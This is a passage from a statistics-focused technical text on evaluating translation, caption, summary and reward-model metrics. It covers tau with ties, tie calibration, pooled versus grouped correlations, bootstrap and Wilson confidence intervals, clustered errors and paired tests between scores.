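A developer could exploit this by rounding scores. Deutsch and colleagues sorted the scores of Metric-X, one of the best metrics of 2022, into buckets of equal width. With few buckets, all the translations of some texts fell into the same bucket, and those texts dropped out of the average. They tended to be the difficult ones, whose translations were similar in quality and had similar scores. The average tau-b over the remaining texts rose substantially, although rounding had only removed information.

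The problem had already affected comparisons between real metrics. In the English–German data, MaTESe, a metric that often gives ties, had an average tau-b of 0.281, ahead of Metric-X with 0.270. But MaTESe's average covered 773 source texts and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the 773 texts where both had a defined result, Metric-X was ahead, with 0.296. Setting undefined results to 0 would keep every text in the average, but it would also penalise a metric for giving equal scores to translations that people had rated equally.

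### Accuracy with ties and tie calibration

Deutsch and colleagues propose replacing tau with an accuracy that counts correct ties as successes:

accuracy with ties = (C + T_xy) / N.

Pairwise accuracy that gives credit for correctly predicted ties is never undefined, so no source text drops out. However, it penalizes metrics that almost never give two translations exactly the same score. In the English–German data, Metric-X had an accuracy of 0.325, while a constant score had 0.534 because people rated the two translations equally in about that share of the pairs.

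Tie calibration corrects for this by treating small score differences as ties. It chooses the threshold, ε, as follows:

1. Compute the absolute score difference for every pair of translations and sort the pairs from the smallest difference to the largest.
2. Start with ε at 0, so that only equal scores are tied, and compute the accuracy.
3. Raise ε to the next difference in the list. Every pair with a difference of at most ε now counts as tied on the metric. It becomes a success if people also tied it and a failure if they did not.
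4. Recompute the accuracy, and continue to the end of the list.
5. Keep the ε that gave the highest accuracy.

Metric W in the example above starts with an accuracy of 9/15. At an ε of 1, five pairs of neighbouring scores become ties. People had tied three of them, so W gains three successes and loses two, which raises its accuracy to 10/15. An ε of 2 gives the same result, and higher values give lower accuracies. V does best with an ε of 0, so its accuracy stays at 14/15. Calibration therefore helps W a little, but W remains well below V.

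On the English–German data, calibration raised Metric-X's accuracy from 0.325 to 0.605 and moved it from 11th place to first. MaTESe came fourth and the GPT-4 metric sixth. The constant score stayed at 0.534, so the best metric beat a useless one by only 0.07. An accuracy of 0.6 looks better against that baseline than against 1.

The threshold is chosen on the same data used to measure accuracy, so the measured accuracy is slightly too high. Deutsch and colleagues checked how well thresholds carry over between the 2021 and 2022 competitions. For English–German, using the other year's threshold changed one metric's accuracy by about 2% in relative terms. For Chinese–English, the threshold did not carry over, probably because people had rated 23% of the pairs as ties in one year and 41% in the other. A calibrated threshold therefore can't be used as a general rule for how large a score difference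 must be to matter.

Calibration also assumes that a given difference means the same anywhere on the scale. But most of the ties it added for Metric-X in the Chinese–English data were between high-scoring translations that were probably both free of errors. The ties also do not form a consistent ranking. With scores of 1, 2 and 3 and an ε of 1, the first two are tied and the last two are tied, but 3 still ranks above 1. Calibration is only safe with a measure that penalises false ties. Under the 2013 formula, which ignores ties, it could improve a metric's result by turning discordant pairs into ties.

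According to *Training and Meta-Evaluating Machine Translation Evaluation Metrics at the Paragraph Level* (2023), calibrated accuracy became an official measure of the competition that year. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues still used it in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) to judge metrics on individual segments, the passages into which the organisers divide the texts. For whole systems, they used soft pairwise accuracy, which takes statistical confidence into account.

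The method also applies to human comparisons with a "no preference" option. The difference between the two scores in a comparison replaces the difference between two translations' scores, and a difference of at most ε counts as a prediction of no preference.

### Pooled and grouped tau

Tau over outputs also depends on which outputs are paired. A pooled tau uses all pairs, including those from different inputs. A tau grouped by input is the average of the taus computed separately for each input's outputs. The translation competition usually grouped by input, but it pooled in 2021 and reported both versions in 2022.

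Pooling can raise a score's tau just because the score recognises easy inputs. In an invented example, people rate three summaries of a simple article 7, 8 and 9, and three summaries of a difficult one 1, 2 and 3. An automatic score gives the first three summaries 9, 8 and 7, and the other three 3, 2 and 1. It ranks the summaries of each article backwards, so the grouped tau is −1. But all nine pairs with one summary from each article are concordant and only six pairs are discordant, so the pooled tau is +0.2. With 100 such articles, each clearly harder than the one before, the pooled tau would be 0.99.

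Real data sets have closer to 100 articles than two. Deutsch and colleagues report that the 2022 English–German data contain about 169 million pairs of translations, but only about 120,000 of these pairs are translations of the same text, so a pooled tau depends almost entirely on comparisons between translations of different texts. For a metric called REUSE, tau-a was 0.046 when pooled but −0.052 when grouped.

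To detect this kind of problem, the organisers of the 2025 competition included a model that predicts translation quality from the source text alone. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) points out that such a model gives every translation of a segment the same score. When scores are pooled across segments, the model could score higher by predicting which texts are hard to translate. When they are grouped by segment, it can be right only about pairs of translations that people tied. Lavie and colleagues report that its segment-level accuracy averaged 0.193, against 0.558 for the best metric.

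The choice between a grouped and a pooled tau depends on how the score will be used. Choosing the best of several outputs for one input calls for a grouped tau. Finding the worst outputs in a large collection requires comparing outputs for different inputs, which a pooled tau measures. A pooled tau makes sense only if the scores share a zero point across inputs, which training on comparisons does not ensure.

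When tau is computed over comparisons between outputs for the same input, a score that depends only on the input gets no credit, because its difference is 0 in every comparison. Tau can still be high because many of the comparisons are easy.

### Detecting the worst captions and ranking the rest

Easy items can account for most of a tau even when the score is computed from every output. Zhang and colleagues show this for image captions that people had rated on a five-level scale. In the test set of Polaris, one of the collections they audited, 24% of the ratings are at the lowest level, mostly because the caption does not belong to the image. Recognising such a caption is necessary but much easier than deciding which of two acceptable captions is better.

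They split tau-c exactly into these two abilities. Let L be the n_L observations with the lowest human score and R the n_R others. Two observations in L are tied on the human score and add nothing to C − D. The pairs with one observation from each group add n_L × n_R × (2 AUC − 1), by the same identity as for yes/no preferences, where the AUC now measures how well the metric separates L from R. The pairs within R add their own concordant minus discordant pairs. Dividing everything by the denominator of tau-c gives

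tau-c = w_det × (2 AUC − 1) + w_rank × tau-c(R),

w_det = (2m / (m − 1)) × (n_L × n_R / n²),

w_rank = (m(m_R − 1) / ((m − 1)m_R)) × (n_R² / n²).

Here m is the number of distinct human scores among all the observations, and m_R is the number within R. The weights depend only on the test set, so they are the same for every metric.

For Polaris, m is 5 and m_R is 4, which gives weights of 0.45 for detection and 0.55 for ranking. The best metric was a vision-language model prompted to rate each caption, given human-written captions for reference. Its AUC was 0.967, so detection contributed 0.45 × 0.934, or 0.42. Its tau-c within R was about 0.33, so ranking contributed 0.18. Detection therefore supplied about 70% of the total of 0.60. On another test set, Flickr8k-CF, where 88% of the observations have the lowest score, detection supplied 97% of the best metric's tau.

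The better metrics are now almost equally good at detection. On Polaris, all the ranked metrics except those that count shared words had an AUC of 0.96 or 0.97, and a difference of 0.01 in AUC changes the total tau by only 0.009. Their tau within R ranged from 0.20 to 0.33, which changes the total by about 0.07. Detection therefore accounts for most of each metric's total tau, but tau within R accounts for most of the difference between metrics. Detection is so easy that comparing each caption's wording with human-written captions, without looking at the image, separated the captions whose only rating was the lowest from the others with an AUC of 0.98.

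Leaving out the lowest scores also changed the order of the metrics. CLIP-S measures how well a caption matches the image, and BLEU-1 counts the words the caption shares with human-written ones. On all three recent test sets, CLIP-S ranked above BLEU-1 when Zhang and colleagues used all the observations and below it when they used only R. On Polaris, BLEU-1 rose from last of 31 metrics to the middle. Zhang and colleagues suggest that human-written captions help separate small differences in quality, whereas CLIP-S was built to tell matching captions from mismatched ones. Versions of CLIP-S that also use human-written captions closed most or all of the gap, which supports this explanation.

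Accuracy on comparisons depends on the mix of items in the same way. Suppose a score is right in 99% of comparisons where one output is plainly broken and in 65% of the others. Its accuracy is 0.79 if 40% of the test comparisons contain a broken output, but 0.68 if only 10% do. Longer items can also give higher accuracy. In *Training and Meta-Evaluating Machine Translation Evaluation Metrics at the Paragraph Level*, accuracy for individual paragraphs rose with the number of sentences in them.

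### Systems of similar quality

The same effect appears when the observations are whole systems. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, re-examined a competition between 75 systems for retrieving text passages. A language model and human assessors had both judged the passages, and the two rankings of the systems had a tau of 0.89. Removing the 15 weakest systems lowered tau to 0.84.

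This change matters more than its size suggests, because the 15 systems were involved in 1,005 of the 2,775 pairs. Ignoring ties, the two values of tau imply that about 1% of those pairs were discordant, against 8% of the pairs among the other 60 systems. More than a third of the evidence for agreement therefore came from pairs that were very easy to rank correctly. Among the top 20 systems, tau was 0.51, which means the two rankings disagreed on about one pair in four.

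Some of that disagreement may come from the human judgments. They covered passages for only 27 queries, and Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that chance could explain some of the differences. A second group of assessors might also have ranked very close systems differently.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, propose a variant of tau that deals with this. It counts only pairs of systems whose human ratings differ by at most a chosen amount, u, and leaves out pairs whose 95% confidence intervals overlap. The remaining pairs are close, but the human ratings still separate them. The formula is otherwise tau-b.

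They applied it to rankings of 18 language models. The human reference was ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. As u became smaller, tau fell sharply for almost every automatic ranking method. With GPT-4o as the judge on one set of prompts, tau fell by 0.25 when the pairs were limited to models within about 40 rating points of each other. Developers often use such rankings to choose between versions of one model, which usually differ little, so tau at a small u is more relevant to them than tau over all pairs of the 18 models.

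## Bootstrap confidence intervals for accuracy

A score's accuracy might be 0.74 on one held-out set and 0.70 or 0.78 on another from the same source. Collecting many test sets to measure this variation would be expensive. *Bootstrap Methods* (Efron, 1979) introduced a way to estimate it from a single sample by drawing many artificial samples from that sample.

### The percentile bootstrap

For a held-out set of n comparisons, the simplest bootstrap interval takes five steps:

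1. Mark each comparison 1 if the score favoured the output that people preferred and 0 if it did not.
2. Draw a comparison at random, note its mark and put it back. Do this n times. The resulting resample contains some comparisons twice or more and, in a large set, leaves out about 37% of them.
3. Compute the accuracy of the resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Sort the accuracies and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% confidence interval. With 10,000 resamples, these are roughly the 250th and 9,750th values.

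The held-out set stands in for the population it came from. The score's accuracy on this set differs from its true accuracy, meaning its accuracy on an unlimited number of comparisons from the same source. We cannot measure that difference, but we can measure how much the score's accuracy on each resample differs from its accuracy on the held-out set. The bootstrap relies on the assumption that the two differences vary in roughly the same way.

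The ends of the interval depend on the few most extreme resamples, so they need many more resamples than a standard error does. DiCiccio and Efron (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, consider 2,000 resamples reasonable for an interval but ten times too many for a standard error. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DualEval*, a method for ranking language models, used only 100 resamples to measure the uncertainty of their rankings. Their intervals extend 1.96 standard deviations, calculated across resamples, to either side of the estimate. This is a sensible choice with so few resamples, because the 2.5th percentile of 100 values would have depended on the lowest two or three.

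The "95%" refers to the procedure used to compute the interval. If 100 teams each collected a test set from the same source and computed an interval from it, about 95 of the intervals should contain the true accuracy. This does not mean that a particular interval, say 0.68 to 0.80, has a 95% probability of containing it. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) notes that people often misread confidence intervals in this way. The interval also applies only to accuracy on comparisons from the same source as the test set.

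### The link to the textbook interval

For accuracy on independent comparisons, the resampling is not actually necessary. If the held-out accuracy is p, each draw has a probability p of landing on a comparison that the score got right. The draws are independent, so the number of correct comparisons in a resample follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Efron uses this case as his simplest example. The resampled accuracies have a mean of p and a standard deviation of

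standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

This is also the standard error in the textbook interval, p ± 1.96 × standard error. When n is large and p is not close to 0 or 1, the binomial distribution is nearly normal, so the percentile bootstrap gives almost the same interval.

Li and colleagues tested two reward models on comparisons between chatbot answers for which a person had picked a winner. On 195 comparisons about coding, a private model from LM Arena had an accuracy of 0.739 and a public one had 0.573. The standard errors are √(0.739 × 0.261/195) = 0.031 and √(0.573 × 0.427/195) = 0.035, so the 95% intervals are roughly 0.68 to 0.80 and 0.50 to 0.64. The lower end of the second interval is 0.504 before rounding, so these data barely distinguish the public model from a coin toss. Both models judged the same comparisons, and a test of the difference in accuracy has to take that into account.

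The private model's accuracy on 120 mathematics comparisons was 0.875, which gives an interval of about 0.82 to 0.93. This is slightly narrower than its coding interval, despite fewer comparisons, because p(1 − p) shrinks as accuracy moves away from 0.5.

The following textbook intervals show how slowly uncertainty falls as the test set grows:

| Comparisons | 95% interval at an accuracy of 0.7 | Width | Width at an accuracy of 0.9 |
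|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50–0.90 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.57–0.83 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.61–0.79 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 0.64–0.76 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.66–0.74 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.67–0.73 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 2,000 | 0.68–0.72 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.69–0.71 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many comparisons. Kim and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.7086 for generated music on 2,035 comparisons without ties. If the comparisons are independent, the interval is about 0.69 to 0.73. With only 200 comparisons, a rise in accuracy from 0.70 to 0.72 after a change to the score is very little evidence that the change helped.

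The bootstrap is more useful for statistics without a simple standard error, such as tau or the probability q that a correct comparison has a larger margin than a wrong one. The five steps stay the same, with the other statistic in place of accuracy. When comparisons are related, the bootstrap can draw whole clusters instead of single comparisons, as *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) does with research papers that each appear in many comparisons.

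### Small test sets and the Wilson interval

Suppose a score gets all 20 comparisons in a small test set right. Every resample then contains only correct comparisons, so the bootstrap interval runs from 1 to 1. The textbook interval also has zero width, because p(1 − p) is 0. Taken literally, both intervals imply that the score never makes an error. But a score with a true accuracy of 0.9 gets 20 out of 20 right about 12% of the time.

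Some test sets are this small. One part of Kim and colleagues' test set had only 20 comparisons. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap and textbook intervals had zero width for language models on a mathematics competition with 15 questions.

The interval that Wilson proposed in 1927 avoids this problem. The textbook method calculates the standard error from the observed accuracy. Wilson's method instead takes each possible true accuracy θ, calculates the standard error that θ would imply, and keeps θ if the observed accuracy is within 1.96 of those standard errors:

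|p − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n).

For 20 out of 20, p is 1, and squaring both sides gives (1 − θ)² ≤ 3.84 × θ(1 − θ)/20. Dividing by 1 − θ and rearranging gives θ ≥ 20/23.84, or 0.84. The Wilson interval therefore runs from 0.84 to 1. In general, with z = 1.96, its ends are

(p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n).

The centre of this interval is not p but a value slightly nearer to 0.5, almost the accuracy the score would have with two more correct comparisons and two more wrong ones. The interval never extends below 0 or above 1, unlike the textbook interval:

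| Correct out of 20 | Textbook | Percentile bootstrap | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.50–0.90 | 0.50–0.90 | 0.48–0.85 |
| 18 | 0.77–1.03 | 0.75–1.00 | 0.70–0.97 |
| 20 | 1.00–1.00 | 1.00–1.00 | 0.84–1.00 |

The binomial distribution also shows how often each method's 95% interval contains the true accuracy. For a score with a true accuracy of 0.9 and test sets of 20 comparisons, the textbook and bootstrap intervals contain 0.9 only about 88% of the time, and the Wilson interval about 96% of the time. Nearly all of the textbook and bootstrap misses come from test sets where the score gets every comparison right.

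Bowyer and colleagues measured this coverage more broadly by simulating tests of language models on questions with right and wrong answers, which have the same statistics as comparisons. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, generated 200 test sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for each one, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% textbook interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap interval, with 10,000 resamples per test set, also fell well short on small sets, while the Wilson interval stayed close to its stated level.

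Bowyer and colleagues saw much the same behaviour when they fixed the true accuracy at 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95 as when they drew it evenly between 0 and 1. The fixed values are a useful check because even draws include many extreme accuracies, where the textbook interval does worst, and few reward models have an accuracy near 0 or 1. They decline to name a sample size above which the textbook interval becomes safe, arguing that no threshold is needed because the better methods are just as easy to use and no worse on large sets.

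Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval, which is calculated by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then updating on the results. For 20 out of 20, its lower limit is also 0.84. Unlike a confidence interval, it has a 95% probability of containing the true accuracy, if one accepts the starting assumption. The Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934, guarantees at least 95% coverage at any sample size, but Bowyer and colleagues consider it wider than necessary. Its lower limit for 20 out of 20 is 0.83.

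Some developers of reward-model benchmarks already use Wilson intervals. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models can tell which of two answers suits a particular user. One accuracy they report is 0.624, with an interval of 0.589 to 0.658. Each subject area has between 763 and 1,074 comparisons, enough to make the Wilson and textbook intervals nearly identical. Ma and colleagues take the narrow intervals as evidence that their ranking of the reward models is robust, but the intervals do not support that claim for the closest models. In arts and entertainment, two models had accuracies of 0.667 and 0.661, each with an interval of roughly 0.63 to 0.70.

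The choice matters more for small subsets. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) uses Wilson intervals partly because some of its subsets have as few as 47 comparisons. At an accuracy of about 0.7, the interval for 47 comparisons runs from 0.56 to 0.81. The paper uses the percentile bootstrap with 10,000 resamples for the average difference between the scores of preferred and rejected answers, because that difference is not a proportion. Language models, not people, labelled its legal benchmark.

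### Bias-corrected intervals

The percentile bootstrap always takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. The BCa interval, short for "bias-corrected and accelerated", adjusts these percentages to the data using two numbers:

- The bias correction, z0, depends on the share of resamples with a value below the original estimate. If the share is one half, z0 is 0. If most resamples are too low, z0 is positive and the interval moves up.
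- The acceleration, a, measures how quickly the standard error changes as the true value changes. For accuracy on n comparisons, the standard error is 0.46/√n at an accuracy of 0.7 but only 0.30/√n at 0.9.

Each end of the interval is then at the percentile

Φ(z0 + (z0 + z)/(1 − a(z0 + z))),

where Φ converts a value on the standard normal scale into a probability, and z is −1.96 for the lower end and +1.96 for the upper end. When z0 and a are both 0, this gives the ordinary percentile interval.

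The adjustment can be large. DiCiccio and Efron applied the method to a measure of spread in blood-cell counts from 20 patients, with resamples simulated from a fitted normal distribution. They found a z0 of 0.226 and an a of 0.105, so their 90% interval ran from the 15.7th to the 99.5th percentile of the resampled values instead of the 5th to the 95th. They warn that the method's advantage in small samples is sometimes less striking when the resamples come directly from the data, as they do when one resamples comparisons.

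Accuracy poses another problem because it can take only n + 1 values, so many resamples equal the estimate exactly. With 14 correct out of 20, 39% of resamples are below 0.7 and 19% are exactly 0.7. Resampled accuracy has no bias here, since its average is exactly 0.7, but the simplest formula for z0 counts only the resamples below the estimate, which gives −0.27 and an interval of 0.40 to 0.85. Counting half of the ties as below the estimate gives a z0 of −0.03 and an interval of 0.45 to 0.85, close to Wilson's 0.48 to 0.85.

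BCa does not help when the score gets 20 out of 20 comparisons right. Every resampled accuracy is 1, so choosing different percentiles does not change the interval. z0 is also not finite, because no resample is below the estimate. The Wilson interval is therefore the better choice for accuracy on independent comparisons, and BCa is more useful for statistics that have no such formula.

### Bootstrapping tau

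Tau over outputs doesn't need a separate bootstrap, because without ties it equals 2p − 1, where p is accuracy. The ends of an accuracy interval can therefore be converted directly. For example, the private reward model's accuracy interval on coding, 0.68 to 0.80, becomes a tau interval of about 0.35 to 0.60.

Tau over comparisons needs a bootstrap confidence interval, but resampling creates a problem for tau that it does not create for accuracy. Tau is computed from pairs of comparisons, and a resample usually contains some comparisons more than once. Two copies of the same comparison have the same score difference and the same human preference, so they form a tied pair that was not in the original data.

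The effect on tau-a, which divides C − D by the number of all pairs, is easy to calculate. Take any two of the n draws in a resample. With probability 1/n they are copies of the same comparison, which add nothing to C − D. Otherwise they are a random pair of different comparisons, and the concordant share minus the discordant share among such pairs is the original tau-a. Therefore

average resampled tau-a = (1 − 1/n) × original tau-a.

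With 250 observations, as in the ΔBLEU study, the factor is 0.996, which would lower a tau of 0.342 by about 0.001. With 10 observations, the factor is 0.9. Small samples are common when the observations are whole systems. If an analyst resampled the 18 language models that Gao and colleagues ranked, a tau-a of 0.90 would average 0.85 across resamples.

This shift usually matters less than the width of the interval, because it shrinks in proportion to 1/n while the width shrinks only as 1/√n. It matters most when n is small and tau is close to 1 or −1. For example, if 10 comparisons without ties have a tau-a of 1, a resample has a tau-a of 1 only if it contains each comparison exactly once, which happens about four times in 10,000. The 97.5th percentile of the resampled values is 0.956, so the 95% percentile interval excludes the observed value of 1.

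Dividing every resampled tau-a by 1 − 1/n corrects the average, but in this example it would put the upper end of the interval at 1.06, and tau cannot exceed 1. It is better to leave out pairs made up of two copies of the same item, from both the numerator and the denominator.

Tau-b does this automatically, because two copies of one comparison are always tied on both the score difference and the preference, and its denominator leaves out such pairs. On average, resampling multiplies C − D and both pair counts in the denominator by 1 − 1/n, so the factor cancels. Tau-b can still be slightly biased in resamples because it is a ratio, but the copies do not systematically pull it towards 0.

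Tau-b has the opposite problem when agreement is perfect. In the example with 10 comparisons, almost every resample has a tau-b of exactly 1, so the interval has zero width, as it does for 20 correct comparisons out of 20. Neither variant gives a usable interval in this case, and reporting the number of comparisons is more informative than reporting either interval.

Tau-c shrinks in the same way as tau-a because its denominator, n²(m − 1)/m, is the same for every resample with the same number of distinct grades, m. But a resample may miss a rare grade, which lowers m. If m falls from 4 to 3, the denominator becomes smaller and tau-c rises by 12.5% for the same C − D. Keeping m at its original value in every resample avoids these jumps.

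With yes/no preferences, some resamples may contain only one kind of outcome. If output A won 9 of 10 comparisons, about 35% of resamples contain no win for B, which leaves tau-b and the AUC undefined. Software that silently drops these resamples computes the interval from an unrepresentative subset. Resamples can also contain copies of the same comparison. Pairs of copies do not affect the AUC, which uses only pairs with different winners, or q, which pairs a correct comparison with a wrong one.

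When the data include each comparison in both orders, the analyst should first draw n comparisons and then add the mirror image of each draw. Drawing 2n entries from the doubled data instead treats each comparison and its mirror image as separate evidence, which makes the interval for accuracy too narrow by a factor of √2. For example, an interval of 0.68 to 0.80 would shrink to about 0.70 to 0.78.

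## Related comparisons and tests between two scores

The textbook, Wilson and ordinary bootstrap intervals all assume independent comparisons, but comparisons in preference data often aren't independent. Several may share a prompt or an image, a handful of systems may have produced all the outputs, and one annotator may have judged hundreds of comparisons. If a prompt asks for a limerick and the score is poor at judging verse, it will probably be wrong about several of that prompt's comparisons. A score that rates one system's outputs too highly will tend to be wrong when that system loses. Comparisons that share a prompt, image, system or annotator form a cluster, and another comparison from the same cluster usually adds less information than one from a new cluster.

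### The design effect

Mark each comparison 1 if the score was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose every cluster has m comparisons, each mark has variance v, and any two marks in the same cluster have correlation r. The variance of a cluster's total is then

m × v + m(m − 1) × r × v = m × v × (1 + (m − 1)r).

Independent comparisons would give m × v. Clustering therefore multiplies the variance of the accuracy by 1 + (m − 1)r, which statisticians call the design effect, and the standard error by the square root of that factor.

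For example, a score might have an accuracy of 0.70 on 400 comparisons, four for each of 100 prompts, with an r of 0.3. The score is then right about a comparison 79% of the time if it is right about another from the same prompt, but only 49% of the time if it is wrong about the other. Without clustering, the 95% interval would extend 4.5 percentage points either side of 0.70. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, so the interval is √1.9 ≈ 1.38 times as wide and extends 6.2 points either side. The 400 comparisons give about as much precision as 210 independent ones.

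Large clusters lose much more. When InstructGPT's labellers ranked nine outputs for a prompt, they produced 36 comparisons. Even at an r of 0.1 the design effect would be 4.5, so those 36 would be worth eight. (In practice r would vary within the cluster, because some of the 36 share an output and others do not.)

Collecting more comparisons for the same prompts can also narrow the interval only so far. With 100 prompts and an r of 0.3, the interval extends at least 4.9 points on either side, however many comparisons each prompt has. With 400 prompts and one comparison each, it extends 4.5 points.

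### Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap

Nobody knows r in advance, but an analyst can estimate the effect of clustering directly from the marks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for tests of language models whose questions come in related groups. For accuracy it amounts to

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over clusters of (number right − expected number right)²),

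where the expected number is the cluster's size times the overall accuracy. In the example above, the expected number is 2.8 per prompt. A prompt with three right answers adds only 0.04 to the sum, and a prompt with none adds 7.84. If the score were right about all four comparisons for 70 prompts and wrong about all four for the other 30, the standard error would be 4.6 points, exactly what 100 independent comparisons would give.

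Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three tests:

| Test | Questions | Clusters | What a cluster shares | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | A passage of text | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | One question in several languages | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | A passage of text | 1.10 |

If the clusters in each test were equal in size, these ratios would imply an r of about 0.54 for DROP, 0.28 for MGSM and 0.09 for RACE-H. DROP and RACE-H both consist of questions about passages but differ widely in r, so the type of data is a poor guide to r. The more than 9,000 questions in DROP gave only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

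Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, but recommends it for more complicated statistics, which would include tau. Resampling single comparisons would repeat the independence mistake, and drawing more resamples would not correct it. The cluster bootstrap instead keeps related comparisons together:

1. Group the comparisons by what they share, such as the prompt. Call the number of groups k.
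2. Draw k groups at random with replacement, and take every comparison in each one. A group drawn twice contributes all its comparisons twice.
3. Compute the accuracy, tau or other statistic on the combined comparisons, then repeat the draw and take percentiles as in the ordinary bootstrap.

Zhang and colleagues sampled whole images this way in their audit of captioning metrics. The Polaris test set has 26,122 ratings of 8,726 captions, which describe only 2,738 images. Analysts can use *evalci* (2026), a Python library for paired and clustered analyses of language model tests.

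The method needs a reasonable number of clusters. With four annotators, there are only 35 different resamples. With five equal clusters, the variance formula behind the bootstrap standard error of an accuracy divides by five where an unbiased estimate would divide by four, which makes the standard error about 11% too small. A single grouping may also miss some of the dependence. Comparisons for different prompts can still involve the same systems, so resampling whole prompts does not account for how the results would vary with different systems.

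### Resampling inputs, systems or both

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, studied this problem for metrics that score summaries. Their data form a table with a row for each summarisation system and a column for each input document, and each cell holds a metric's score and a human score. They compared three ways to draw a resample:

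- Drawing documents and keeping all the systems gives an interval for new documents summarised by these same systems.
- Drawing systems and keeping all the documents gives an interval for new systems on these same documents.
- Drawing both gives an interval for new systems on new documents, which is how people normally use a metric.

To test how well the intervals hold for other systems and documents, they randomly split both the systems and the documents in half. They used one half of each to compute a 95% interval for a metric's correlation with human scores, then checked whether the interval contained the correlation in the other halves. They repeated this 1,000 times on each of three data sets. The system-level correlation uses each system's average scores, and the summary-level correlation is calculated across summaries of the same document, then averaged over documents.

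| What the bootstrap drew | TAC'08, system / summary level | SummEval | REALSumm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 58% / 70% | 70% / 73% | 68% / 62% |
| Systems | 76% / 72% | 81% / 73% | 80% / 72% |
| Both | 82% / 92% | 98% / 93% | 94% / 88% |

Deutsch and colleagues compare these figures with 95% and conclude that drawing both systems and documents works best. But 95% is too high a target, because the correlation in the other halves is also an estimate with sampling error. If the two estimates were normally distributed and equally precise, a correct 95% interval around one would contain the other about 83% of the time. Judged against 83%, drawing both gives intervals that are mostly a little too wide, and drawing only systems gives intervals that are slightly too narrow. Drawing only documents still falls well short of 83%, which suggests that the choice of systems matters more than the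 choice of documents.

The intervals from drawing both were wide. For ROUGE-2, a metric that counts two-word sequences shared with a reference summary, the interval for the system-level Kendall's tau was 0.49 to 0.74 on TAC'08, with 58 systems, and −0.09 to 0.84 on SummEval, with 16. Deutsch and colleagues translate the SummEval interval into an error rate of 9% to 54% when ROUGE-2 ranks two systems, though they consider the extremes unlikely. Intervals on REALSumm were generally narrower, perhaps because its creators chose summaries with a wide range of metric scores, which are easier to rank.

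Computing the metric on more documents can reduce this uncertainty without further human judgments. People had judged summaries of only 100 documents in SummEval and REALSumm, and researchers had usually computed the metrics' scores on the same 100. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) instead computed each system's metric score on all 11,490 test documents. The intervals became 51% narrower on average on SummEval and 16% narrower on REALSumm. These figures come from resampling only the documents, so they apply only to the systems tested.

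The human rankings remained noisy. When systems were ranked using two random draws of 100 judged documents, the tau between the two rankings was only about 0.80 to 0.85. According to the 2022 paper, training annotators better would probably help more than collecting more judgments. The method also does not improve accuracy on single comparisons, where each one needs a human verdict.

Annotators also add variation. In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) adapted the same bootstrap to resample annotators. Three people judged each of 120 long summaries for factual faithfulness, either by giving the whole summary one rating or by marking each clause as faithful or not. Marking clauses reduced the average standard deviation between annotators from 14.0 to 7.8 points on a 100-point scale. On summaries of biomedical articles, it reduced the average uncertainty in a metric's correlation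 with human scores from 0.35 to 0.15 without adding summaries.

### Testing two scores on the same comparisons

Checking whether two scores' separate confidence intervals overlap is a poor way to tell whether one score is better than the other. When the scores share a test set, an unusually easy sample raises both accuracies, so the difference between them can be much more certain than either accuracy alone.

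The paired bootstrap uses this. For each resample, the analyst draws one set of comparisons, or whole clusters if the comparisons are related, computes both scores' accuracies on it, and records the difference. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval. If it excludes 0, the test set provides evidence that the two scores differ in accuracy. The same procedure works for a difference in tau.

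For accuracy on independent comparisons, there is also a simple formula, because comparisons on which both scores are right or both are wrong cancel out. Let b be the number that only the first score gets right and c the number that only the second gets right. Then

difference in accuracy = (b − c)/n,

standard error ≈ √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Kim and colleagues tested TuneJury, their score for generated music, on 2,035 comparisons, once with the text prompt and the audio and once with the audio alone. The results differed on 169 comparisons. The setting with text was correct on 89 of these and the audio-only setting on 80. The difference in accuracy is 0.44 percentage points with a standard error of 0.64, so the 95% interval runs from −0.8 to +1.7 points. If they had tested the two settings on separate test sets of the same size, the interval would have extended 2.8 points on either side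 instead of 1.3.

McNemar's test uses the same two counts. If the settings were equally accurate, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss, so b and c should be similar. The test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 9² / 169 = 0.48,

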